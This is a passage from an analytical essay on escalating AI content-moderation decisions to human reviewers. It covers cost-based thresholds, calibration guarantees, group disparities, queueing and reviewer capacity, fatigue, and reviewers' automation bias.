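| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Leave up or review |
| 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Remove or review |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Remove |

Human review has a lower expected loss than leaving a comment up or removing it when the probability that the comment is toxic is between 0.1 and 0.5. The advantage is largest at a probability of 1/6, where leaving the comment up and removing it have the same expected loss.

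The two-cost formula gives the same limits when applied to each verdict separately. The system should leave a comment up only if the probability that it is harmless is at least 90% (1 − 0.5/5), but it may remove a comment if the probability that it is toxic is at least 50% (1 − 0.5/1). A single confidence threshold for both verdicts would not work, because a comment that is 85% likely to be harmless should go to a human reviewer, while one that is 55% likely to be toxic should be removed without review.

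Yadav uses the share of raters who called a comment toxic as its probability of toxicity, so review saves nothing on comments that divide people evenly. This result depends on the low cost assigned to wrongful removal and on the cost of review, so it doesn't show that such comments never need a human reviewer. If removing a harmless comment also cost 5, review would have the lowest cost at probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and it would save the most on evenly divided comments. If the original costs stayed the same but a review cost 0.2, that range would be 0.04 to 0.8. With a review cost of 1, which Yadav also tried, review would never save anything, because removal cannot cost more than 1.

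If the aim is to give a person authority over contested cases, the calculation also leaves out the main reason for review. Yadav recognizes that a contested comment may have no true answer and describes escalation as shifting authority and liability to a person. But the calculation assigns no value to that shift, so it counts a review as worthwhile only if the review costs less than the errors it prevents.

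A penalty for deciding contested posts automatically, as in learning to defer, would correct this. With a penalty of 0.2, human review would have the lowest expected loss for probabilities between 0.06 and 0.7. A penalty of 0.5 or more would send every contested post to a person.

The calculation also treats each post separately. If the reviewer explains her decision on the post about believers, her reasons can guide decisions on the next hundred posts like it, so the review may be worth far more than its effect on a single post.

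### How many escalated posts are contested

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms when contested cases are rare. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive and 5% of them are contested. The system escalates 80% of the contested posts and 15% of the others. It catches 400 contested posts and misses 100, but it also flags 1,425 of the 9,500 other posts. Reviewers receive 1,825 posts, and only 22% of them are contested.

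Changing the threshold changes both the 80% and the 15%. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold while keeping the signal the same, assuming that the scores of contested posts and of other posts follow bell curves of equal width.

| Contested posts caught | Other posts flagged | Posts escalated | Contested share of escalated posts | Contested posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 775 | 39% | 200 |
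| 80% | 15% | 1,825 | 22% | 100 |
| 90% | 28% | 3,110 | 14% | 50 |
| 95% | 41% | 4,370 | 11% | 25 |

As the platform catches a larger share of contested posts, each additional one takes more reviews to find. Raising the share from 80% to 90% takes 1,285 extra reviews to find 50 more posts, or about 26 reviews per post. Raising it from 90% to 95% takes about 50 reviews per post. The platform should escalate more posts only while leaving another contested post to the machine would be worse than paying for the reviews needed to find it.

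The share of contested posts in the queue matters just as much. Wawer and Chudziak counted the top quarter of their items as high-disagreement cases. If a quarter of the 10,000 posts were contested, the same rates of 80% and 15% would produce 3,125 escalated posts, 64% of them contested. A signal that looks precise in such a test can therefore send reviewers mostly false alarms on a live platform if few posts there are contested.

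The example is also optimistic about the signal. Under the bell-curve assumption, catching 80% of contested posts while flagging 15% of the rest requires an AUROC of about 0.91. Wawer and Chudziak's four states reached 0.72, and they predicted annotator disagreement, which is only a stand-in for contestedness. At 0.72, catching 80% of contested posts would mean flagging about half of the rest. Reviewers would receive more than 5,000 posts, about 8% of them contested, compared with 5% if the platform had picked posts at random.

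### Choosing a threshold from labeled cases

The cost formulas need accurate probabilities, and models' stated probabilities are often wrong. Another approach is to choose a tolerable error rate and use a sample of labeled cases to find a threshold that meets it. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer.

Their confidence score is the average probability from prompting one model five times, each time with a different set of example judgments. Where the data allowed, each set came from a different annotator. If the average was too close to even, the system passed the case to a stronger model, not a person, which is what "Escalate" in the title means. If the strongest model was also unsure, the system abstained.

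For a single model, the method works as follows:

1. People label a calibration set. The main experiments used 500 cases.
2. The user chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with the human labels, such as 10%, and a tolerable chance that the guarantee fails, which was also 10% in the experiments.
3. The system starts with a very high confidence threshold and counts how many calibration cases clear it and how many of those verdicts disagree with the label.
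4. It computes an upper bound, which is the highest true rate of disagreement that would still produce so few disagreements at least 10% of the time.
5. If the bound is no higher than the tolerable rate, the system lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

If 100 cases clear the threshold and 5 verdicts disagree with the labels, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is 9.1% and the threshold passes. With 6 disagreements, the bound is 10.3% and it fails. The bound is higher for small samples, so even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 cases to pass.

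The safety margin makes the system much more likely to meet its target. Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement for a collection of text summaries and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The system decided 55.7% of the cases on average and met the target in 90.8% of the runs. When they instead chose a threshold for GPT-4 Turbo that just met the target on the calibration set, the system decided a similar share of cases, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of the runs.

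*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less strict test. The model compares each pair of texts twice, in both orders, so that a preference for whichever text comes first cancels out. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average probability. For each possible threshold, the system adds up a score over the calibration cases it would decide. With a target error rate of 10%, each right verdict subtracts 0.1 and each wrong verdict adds 0.9. The system picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower, which leaves room for one new case to go wrong.

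With 91 right verdicts and 9 wrong ones, the total is exactly −1, so the threshold passes. Jung and colleagues' test would allow only 5 errors in 100. The looser test has a weaker guarantee. The error rate will meet the target on average over many possible calibration sets, but it may be higher with any particular set.

The proof of this weaker guarantee has a gap because it treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though the system chose the threshold to suit the calibration cases. Suppose a model is wrong 12% of the time however confident it is, so no threshold can bring its error rate down to 10%. In 28% of calibration sets, its ten most confident verdicts will all be right by luck. The total then reaches −1 and the system accepts a threshold, but new verdicts are still wrong 12% of the time. Jung and colleagues' method would accept such a threshold in at most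 10% of calibration sets.

The gap may matter little when confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones reasonably well. In Badshah and colleagues' main tests, which covered four models and three datasets, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9% for a target of 10%.

A strict target can leave most cases undecided. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 70B decided every case with a target of 25%, but it decided 54% of cases with a target of 10% and only 7% with a target of 5%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later paper, reports that giving uncertain cases a second kind of automatic evaluation increases the share of cases decided while keeping a guarantee, but it leaves subjective questions to future work.

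### What the guarantee means where people split

Both methods aim to agree with human labels, but a decision can match those labels without being right or legitimate. When a case has several labels, Jung and colleagues use the majority's choice as the target. If 55 of 100 people would remove a post, a model that removes it counts as agreeing with humans, even though the other 45 would not remove it. Badshah and colleagues exclude ties, so their tests omit comparisons in which people saw no clear winner.

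If the target is a single person's verdict, the guarantee becomes expensive, because even the majority's verdict often fails to match it. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of cases on which a system must abstain when its average error rate μ is above the target α:

(μ − α) / (M − α)

where M is the highest error rate on any kind of case. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has an M of 50%, reached when people are evenly split. If it fails to match a random person 30% of the time on average and the target is 10%, the system must abstain on at least half the cases. It may need to abstain on more, because the formula allows for a signal that finds the worst cases perfectly.

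The guarantees also concern averages, which can hide a high error rate on contested cases. Suppose a system decides 1,000 posts. It is wrong on 76 of 950 easy posts and on 24 of 50 posts that divide people almost evenly. Its overall error rate is 10%, which meets the target, but its decisions on the contested posts match the labels about as often as coin flips would.

There is some evidence that the method of Jung and colleagues abstains more often on cases that divide people. They collected three to five human judgments on each comparison from a set of chatbot conversations. The majority's share of the judgments averaged 0.90 on comparisons the models decided and 0.82 on those where they abstained. With so few judgments per comparison, an evenly divided public would still produce an average of about 0.7, so 0.82 indicates a fair amount of disagreement. But the gap between 0.90 and 0.82 is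 small enough that the models must also have decided many comparisons that divided people.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this by calibrating on texts from some chatbots and testing on texts from others, and the guarantee held. Moderation can also change when a news event brings new insults, or when the platform rewrites its policy and makes the old labels obsolete. The platform would then have to label a new sample before it could rely on the guarantee again.

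For the authority purpose, the main problem is that both guarantees limit the error rate among automatic verdicts but not the share of contested cases that never reach a person. A platform could adapt the first method by testing its threshold on cases that people have already judged to be contested. To be 90% confident that the system misses no more than 10% of contested cases, the platform would need 22 of these test cases, and the system would have to catch them all. If 5% of posts are contested, finding 22 would mean examining about 440 posts carefully enough to tell a conflict of values from a missing fact.

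### Who should set the costs

Which unreviewed posts the system removes depends on how bad it is to leave a toxic post up compared with removing a harmless one. If leaving a toxic post up is five times as bad, the system removes every unreviewed post with a probability of toxicity above 17%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it removes only those above 50%. A post that 30% of people would call toxic is therefore removed only in the first case.

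Yadav calls these costs a contested value choice and reports results for a range of them. Whoever sets the ratio between the costs has partly decided how the platform treats posts like the one about believers, before any reviewer sees one. This is a reason to leave the ratio to the person who writes the policy and is accountable for it, rather than to the engineer who tunes the system.

The platform may not weigh errors against reviews fairly either. It pays for the reviews, while the targets of abuse and the authors of wrongly removed posts suffer most of the harm from errors. If the platform counts only its own expenses, it will set w too low relative to c and escalate too few cases. The people harmed by errors therefore have a claim to some say in the ratio of w to c.

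When nobody specifies how much worse an error is than a human review, a model that decides for itself whether to escalate still applies an implicit threshold. GPT-5-mini's threshold would be right if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano's if it were eleven times as bad.

### One threshold for different groups

Applying the same threshold to everyone can still treat groups unequally. Suppose a model judges 100 posts in a particular dialect and gets 60 right. It mistakes some of the dialect's ordinary words for abuse, so it makes many of its errors with high confidence. The system escalates the 40 posts on which the model is least confident, and the model was right about 30 of them. Of the 60 decisions that remain automatic, 30 are wrong. Escalation has reduced the accuracy of automatic decisions for this group from 60% to 50%, even if it has raised accuracy for everyone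 else.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They tested image and text classifiers on five datasets, each divided into groups where a misleading shortcut worked and groups where it failed. On a photograph dataset, abstaining more often lowered the worst group's accuracy. On Civil Comments, where the groups depended on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

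These models are much older than current language models, but the problem, confident errors concentrated in one group, doesn't depend on the type of model. Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities by training models to be about equally accurate on every group before any abstention. This method requires knowing the groups during training.

A statistical guarantee for the average error rate doesn't protect each group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on exam questions, grouped by features such as difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials.

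The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each group, with broader groups as a fallback. On one of the two exams, this eliminated the observed violations for two of the models but reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the other exam, those two models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the limit for some group. The groups were kinds of questions, not people, so the effect may not be the same size in moderation.

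Separate thresholds also require more labels. If a platform wants one guarantee to cover five groups, it can divide the 10% chance of failure among them, allowing 2% for each. With an error limit of 10%, the minimum number of error-free calibration cases rises from 22 in total to 38 in each group. That many may be hard to collect for a small community.

Equalizing a statistical rate across groups can make outcomes less equal once people act on the results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments in which people answered questions with the help of a model's list of possible answers. People's accuracy improved less evenly across groups when the lists were equally likely to contain the right answer for every group than when that likelihood was set only as an average over all groups.

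Groups may also differ in how often their cases go to a human reviewer. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured this in models that predict students' answers and abstain on a fifth of cases. Abstention rates were nearly equal for girls and boys, at 19–22%, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to older students' harder questions and does not consider it unfair. A moderation platform that found a similar gap between dialects would have to check whether posts in one dialect were harder to judge or the model had been trained on too few of them.

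In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that a formally neutral uncertainty threshold can amount to unlawful discrimination under UK equality law. They consider a lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Applicants from groups with sparse credit records would more often be assessed without a prediction, would wait longer, and would depend more on which officer handled their case. Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show officers every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, though they say it is unclear whether this improves decisions. They argue from hypothetical cases and do not measure how often such harm occurs.

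In moderation, more frequent review is a disadvantage if the platform hides posts while they wait. Speakers whose dialect makes the models disagree will then be silenced more often and for longer, even if reviewers restore every post. If the posts stay up, these speakers lose little, and a person more often reads what they wrote before it can be removed.

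## Reviewer workload and limited capacity

### From escalation rates to hours

If a platform hides posts until a person has reviewed them, the wait depends on how many posts it escalates and how many reviewers it employs. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive in a day, each review takes five minutes, and the AI models disagree as often as they did in Wawer and Chudziak's 1,000-item test. Reviewing every post the models disagree on (76.2%) would take 635 hours, while reviewing only those where they disagree but give similar reasons (12.7%) would take 106. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on the queue, the platform needs about 91 reviewers for the first rule and 15 for the second.

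The smaller figure holds only if the search for context settles every split in which the models give different reasons. If the search failed for one in five of these splits and the system escalated them, reviewers would receive another 1,270 posts a day, doubling their work. Wawer and Chudziak did not measure workload or review time, but they propose a study with human reviewers that would measure both.

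A panel may split much less often on ordinary traffic than it did on their stratified sample. In a 2023 audit by Weerasooriya and colleagues, nearly half of the news comments received no flag from the nine classifiers, and about 17.5% received exactly one. A threshold of 0.8 requires eight of the nine to agree, so roughly a third of the comments would go to human reviewers, taking about 280 hours per 10,000 comments. Escalating only the five-to-four splits (10.1%) would take 84 hours. A platform would get a better estimate by running its own panel on a week of its own posts.

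Outside moderation, *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) reports a rate of 21.7% for a system that labels e-commerce data. Its two models were right on no more than 40% of the cases meant for human review, compared with 75–80% of the rest, so the system picked out cases where people might help.

The largest platforms would not have enough reviewers for any of these rates. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer handled 12 posts an hour for 150 hours a month, they could read 27 million posts, or about one in 2,200.

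### A fixed number of reviews

A platform with a fixed staff can decide how many posts to escalate by how many its reviewers have time to read. It ranks the day's posts by a signal and escalates from the top until it reaches that number. If reviewers can read 1,000 posts, they get the top tenth on a day with 10,000 posts and the top twentieth when a news event brings 20,000. The threshold rises with traffic, so a post that would reach a person on a quiet day may get an automatic decision during an election.

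*Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that only the order of the scores matters for this method. Any rescaling that keeps the order selects the same cases, so the scores need no calibration. They do need to be fine enough to rank posts, and votes often aren't. If 3,000 posts receive a three-to-two vote and reviewers have time for 1,000 of them, the vote can't determine which 1,000 to review. *Auditing the Judge* breaks such ties at random, but a platform could use a second score instead.

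If the aim is accuracy, that score should reflect more than the chance of an error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, how much harm it causes and the resources the review requires. Suppose the model is wrong on 40% of long videos, which take 20 minutes to review, and on 20% of short comments, which take four. A reviewer who is always right would correct an average of 1.2 errors in an hour of reviewing videos and three in an hour of reviewing comments, even though the videos are riskier. The paper's test only modestly supports the idea. With a review budget of 20%, ranking by risk and ranking by review value left almost the same exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but this depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can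 act on.

A ranking can also send reviewers to the wrong cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studied models' answers to financial questions, including wrong answers given with high confidence. When reviewers could check 20% of all answers, rankings based on the model's output caught 7–25% of these confident errors, while random selection would have caught 20%. Rankings based on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 26–40%. A platform that rents its models usually cannot use probes because it has no access to that activity.

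If the purpose of review is to give people authority over value choices, a fixed budget means that staffing determines how many of those choices they make. The platform could instead count the cases that its criteria leave open and hire enough reviewers for them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) does something similar in a test of automated evaluation. It sets its reference review budget at 2,222 of 26,710 judgments (8.3%), the number in which the evidence on the separate criteria did not support the evaluator's verdict. A moderation policy would need criteria explicit enough for such a count, and the policy on criticism of religion may not have them.

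### How queues grow

A staff that is large enough on average can still fall behind, because posts arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. Consider one reviewer who handles 12 posts an hour on average. If arrivals and review times are random, a standard queueing formula gives the mean time from a post's arrival to the decision:

mean time in hours = 1 / (12 − arrivals per hour)

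| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean number of posts waiting or under review | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 11 | 60 minutes |
| 11.8 | 98% | 59 | 5 hours |

At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. Some posts also take much longer than the average. With 11 arrivals an hour, one post in 20 takes more than three hours.

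A platform that keeps its reviewers busy nearly all the time will therefore be slow to act on urgent posts, such as a threat against a named person. If the reviewer works in order of arrival, the threat may wait behind a dispute about religious schools. Suppose one of the 11 posts each hour is urgent, and the reviewer always takes an urgent post next, after finishing her current one. The mean time for urgent posts falls from 60 minutes to 10, and the mean time for the rest rises only to 65. This works as long as urgent posts are few and the system can recognize them. Disagreement among the models won't help the system recognize urgent posts, since the models may disagree about a joke while agreeing completely about a threat.

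*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) measures the harm of waiting by the number of views a post collects before review, which varies greatly between posts and can't be known in advance. This measure suits posts that stay up while they wait, but it misses the harm that delay does to the author of a hidden post, which collects no views. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) analyzes how a wrong prediction about one job delays others. For example, a harmless post marked urgent can delay the review of a real threat.

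Sharing a queue reduces waiting considerably. Ten reviewers who share 110 posts an hour are each as busy as one who receives 11 alone, but the mean time to a decision is about 9 minutes instead of 60, because whoever is free takes the next post. Sharing does not help with posts that only one person can judge. If a platform sends every post in a certain dialect to the one reviewer who speaks it, she needs more spare capacity than her colleagues.

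Moderators don't necessarily work through a queue in order. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators who together oversee more than 400 communities. Some treated the review queue as a daily checklist, while others looked through it for patterns across their community. Many found that the queue gave them too little information to decide, and they had trouble coordinating reviews with each other. The formula is therefore a guide to how quickly waiting times grow as spare capacity runs out, but it can't forecast the delay for a particular team.

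### Letting the backlog move the threshold

Each escalated case makes later ones wait longer, so the loss from escalating a case depends on how many are already waiting. The simple calculation put the threshold at 1 − c/w, where c is the loss from a review and w is the loss from a wrong verdict. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best rule has the same form when experts have limited capacity, except that c also includes the expected delay from adding one more case.

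Suppose an error counts as four reviews, and every five minutes of waiting or review counts as a tenth of a review. With an empty queue, an escalated case takes five minutes, so c is 1.1 reviews and the threshold is 72.5%. With nine cases ahead of it, the case takes 50 minutes on average, so c is 2 reviews and the threshold is 50%. A verdict that is 60% likely to be right therefore goes to a person when the queue is empty but not when nine cases are ahead. Counting the delay to cases that arrive later would lower both thresholds.

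*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) proves that a system should escalate cases less readily as its backlog grows. When the model becomes less reliable, however, the system should escalate more and let the queue grow for a time. The paper identifies a limit beyond which no rule can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue finite. If acceptable accuracy requires 15 reviews an hour and the staff can do 12, the platform has to hire people or accept more errors.

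In practice the system doesn't know how often the model is right, and learns this only once experts have reviewed the cases it escalated. If the model happens to be right in the first few cases reviewed at some confidence level, a simple average will make it look highly accurate. The system may then stop escalating such cases and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that uses a pessimistic estimate, close to the lowest accuracy that still fits the reviews so far, and escalates more while it has little evidence. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, provided the model's accuracy at each confidence level is not too close to the threshold. In a test with 50,000 medical questions and a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts finished each case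 before the next arrived, but was essential for keeping losses low when they were slower.

Lykouris and Weng's moderation algorithm sorts posts into types and estimates the expected harm of letting the machine decide posts of each type. A type that is harmless on average can still deserve review if its posts vary a lot in harm, because a reviewer can pick out the few bad ones. The algorithm escalates a post when its type's expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, exceeds the number of posts of that type already waiting. Reviewers then take posts from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review that type.

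In one simulation, an average of 0.4 borderline posts and 0.2 mostly harmless ones arrived per time step. Reviewers could finish an average of 0.38 posts per step (0.45 for four fifths of the time and 0.1 for the rest), so a fixed rule that escalates every borderline post makes the queue keep growing. The algorithm performed almost as well as an idealized benchmark with the same capacity. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, even the one that adjusted to known changes in arrivals and staffing.

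Another simulation shows why some reviews should be reserved for teaching the system. It had two types of post, one of which always had the longer queue. Without the reserved reviews, the algorithm sent reviewers no posts of the other type in 100,000 steps, so it misjudged that type, 95% of which was harmful. The full algorithm lets one post at a time jump the queue when its label would be informative enough.

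Both teams assume that reviewers always find the right answer, so their results apply only when the purpose of human review is accuracy. A platform could still assign a penalty to deciding contested posts automatically and weigh it against the delay. But it would then automate more of the value choices on busy days, for reasons unrelated to the posts. A platform that wants people to make those choices has a good reason to let contested posts wait and to shorten the queue by automating cases where the only question is accuracy.

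### Dividing cases among several reviewers

Limits on how many cases each reviewer can take complicate the choice of reviewer. Suppose Ana and Ben each have time for one post. Ana would be right 95% of the time about the first post and 90% about the second, while Ben would be right 90% and 60% of the time. A system that gives each post in turn to the best available person sends the first to Ana and the second to Ben, for an average of 1.55 right verdicts. Sending the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises the average to 1.80.

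Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates the right answer for each case, and another estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right. A solver then searches for the best assignment without exceeding any reviewer's capacity. Training requires only one reviewer's past verdict per case, which makes the method more practical than those that need verdicts from the whole team.

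They tested the method on simulated applications for bank accounts, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst handled about a tenth of the cases, as did the model. The method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the main alternative in five of six scenarios, but no better than random assignment in the sixth. In one of the five, the cost per 100 cases was 3.40, compared with 3.63 for the alternative, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the model alone. The method planned the whole batch together, whereas the alternative sent each case to the analyst who seemed best among those with capacity left. The alternative also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently, so planning the whole batch may explain only part of the gain.

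Alves and colleagues also object to training the model and the handover rule together, which lets the model specialize in the cases it keeps. If reviewers are suddenly unavailable, it has to decide cases it never learned to handle. Assigning cases by ability can also be unfair to reviewers, because the best one may receive all the hardest cases and then look worse than her colleagues in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data.

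Other papers use similar terms for limits on different quantities. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo and Mohri, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed to train a handover rule, but it doesn't limit reviewers' daily load. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) sets a long-run limit for each person or model and learns what each is good at while the system runs. A long-run limit still allows reviewers to be overloaded on some days, so it wouldn't prevent the delays in the table of arrivals.

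### Fatigue, rare cases and distress

The figure of 12 posts an hour holds only if a reviewer is as careful with the last post of the day as with the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite psychological research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention and accuracy during long or repetitive tasks. They also cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day when he had read 162 cases, against a typical load of 50, though one example can't show how often overload causes errors.

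Their system counts the cases a reviewer has handled in a session and assumes that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and later declines. On one example curve, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls toward 50%. In a session of 100 cases, accuracy would be about 73% after 50. The system learns to save the reviewer for cases where she helps most and to leave more to the model as she tires. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, even with fatigue patterns that were not in its training data. But the reviewers were simulated using the same kind of curve, so the tests provide little evidence of how fast real moderators tire.

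Tiredness may affect moral judgment differently from image classification. A tired reviewer can overlook a coded insult, much as a tired radiologist can overlook a shadow. With the post about believers, she may instead stop reading the thread or weighing the other side, and settle for whichever verdict is easiest to justify. Accuracy scores would not reveal this, because the post has no right answer. Handing the post to the model because she is tired would defeat the purpose of asking her. It makes more sense to hold the post until the next morning, unless the delay would do serious harm.

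The share of false alarms in a review queue matters as well as the queue's length. People who receive many needless warnings, such as hospital staff, tend to respond to them less carefully, which is called alert fatigue. A related problem in visual search is the low-prevalence effect, in which people checking X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. The closest parallel in moderation is a rare slur or coded threat among harmless posts. The size of the effect in visual search is a poor guide for value conflicts, because they are not objects that a reviewer either spots or misses. Still, a reviewer who has just handled fifty routine posts may treat the next one as routine too.

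A stricter threshold helps with this, but the system then misses more contested cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a reviewer who reads 84 posts a day would see about 33 contested posts if the system escalated 775 posts, and about 9 if it escalated 4,370.

Reading violent or hateful material for hours can also harm moderators' mental health. Escalating only the posts on which models disagree may spare them some of it, because models often all agree on the most extreme posts. But it removes the easy decisions too, so reviewers spend more of their day on posts that are both unpleasant and hard to judge. Breaks and daily limits on exposure reduce the strain, but they also reduce the spare capacity that keeps queues short. If a reviewer receives 11 posts an hour and longer breaks lower her average from 12 reviews an hour to 11.5, the mean time to a decision doubles from one hour to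 two. A platform that introduces such limits without hiring more people or escalating fewer posts will soon be under pressure to drop them.

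## Whether reviewers add judgment or repeat the machine's verdict

Reviewers can repeat the models' verdict even when a platform employs enough of them and gives each one enough time. If the screen shows that three of five copies voted to remove the post about believers, and the reviewer clicks "remove" for that reason alone, the models have decided the case, even though the platform can say that a person made the final decision.

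One can count errors with and without reviewers when a post has a right answer, but not when the post is contested. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes the same difficulty in law. Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers are expected to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and whether a hiring decision is discriminatory depends heavily on context and on how judges see it. If nobody knows what the unbiased outcome would have been, it is hard to show that the machine influenced the overseer unduly.

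### Signs of judgment without a right answer

When a reviewer uses facts the models lacked, that can be evidence that she is adding her own judgment. She might, for example, open the profile of an author who used a reclaimed slur. This is the easiest sign to check, because you can look in her notes for anything outside the models' input. It helps less with a post about believers, where she and the models may have read the same thread.

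A reviewer may also give reasons specific to the case. For example, "The objection to public funding would stand without the insult to everyone who holds the faith" addresses a particular post and gives a colleague who disagrees something to answer, whereas "Violates the policy on religion" would fit thousands of posts. But people can make up reasons after deciding, and a reviewer who sees the panel's justifications can paraphrase one.

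Reviewers should give similar cases similar verdicts. If a reviewer removes a post about believers of one faith and a week later keeps the same post about a different faith, she should be able to point to a relevant difference. Consistency is weaker evidence of good judgment than inconsistency is of bad judgment, because a reviewer who always copies the panel of AI models is exactly as consistent as the panel.

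A reviewer also has to be willing to override the machine. A low override rate doesn't show that she is unwilling, because the machine may usually be right. Suppose there are two possible verdicts and reviewers' own mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. On a queue of easy posts, the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer who never looks at its verdict is wrong 2% of the time. They disagree on 6.8% of posts. On a queue of hard posts, the machine is wrong 40% of the time. Another reviewer copies its verdict on 80% of these posts and judges the rest herself, with an error rate of 20%. She overrides the machine on 8.8% of posts, a higher rate than the first reviewer's, even though she usually copies it.

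Researchers can learn more by varying what the machine recommends. They can show half the reviewers a post marked "remove" and the other half the same post marked "keep". If 70% of those who saw "remove" take it down, and only 30% of those who saw "keep" do, then, ignoring sampling error, at least 40% of reviewers would have given whichever verdict they were shown. This test needs no right answer, so they can use it on moral decisions.

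### What a split panel gives the reviewer to copy

Automation bias can lead people to follow an automated aid's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem the aid did not flag (an error of omission). *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes this distinction from research on people and tests whether language models defer to their tools in the same way. A moderator commits an error of commission if she removes a harmless joke because the panel voted to remove it. She commits an error of omission if the panel's justifications cover only an insult and she overlooks a threat in the same post.

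A reviewer who learns only that the models disagreed has no single verdict to copy and must decide for herself. If her screen shows the majority's verdict, such as "remove", she has a recommendation to follow. If the screen also leaves out the vote count, she can't tell from it whether the vote was three to two or unanimous.

Showing reviewers the justifications for both verdicts would weaken the majority's influence, but a reviewer with a settled opinion will find a defense of it among the five texts. Her notes will then contain a reason specific to the case, even though she did not think of it herself and may not have weighed it against the others.

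### Wrong advice on questions with right answers

Trained professionals can follow a machine against the evidence in front of them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The researchers supplied a deliberately wrong AI suggestion for 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

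The same paper cites Gaube and colleagues, who gave people human-written advice but attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly lowered people's accuracy regardless of the label. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

Lab studies of court decisions have found much smaller effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, reports that participants in one study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' because participants who already agreed with the algorithm had no reason to change their predictions. In another study, people who saw algorithmic recommendations predicted better than people who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

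In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something.

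For a platform that escalates posts to catch errors, the meta-analysis is a reason to send reviewers only the posts they judge better than the panel does, which is the aim of learning to defer. The meta-analysis is much less relevant to value choices, because every experiment in it needed a way to score performance.

### Moral advice from machines

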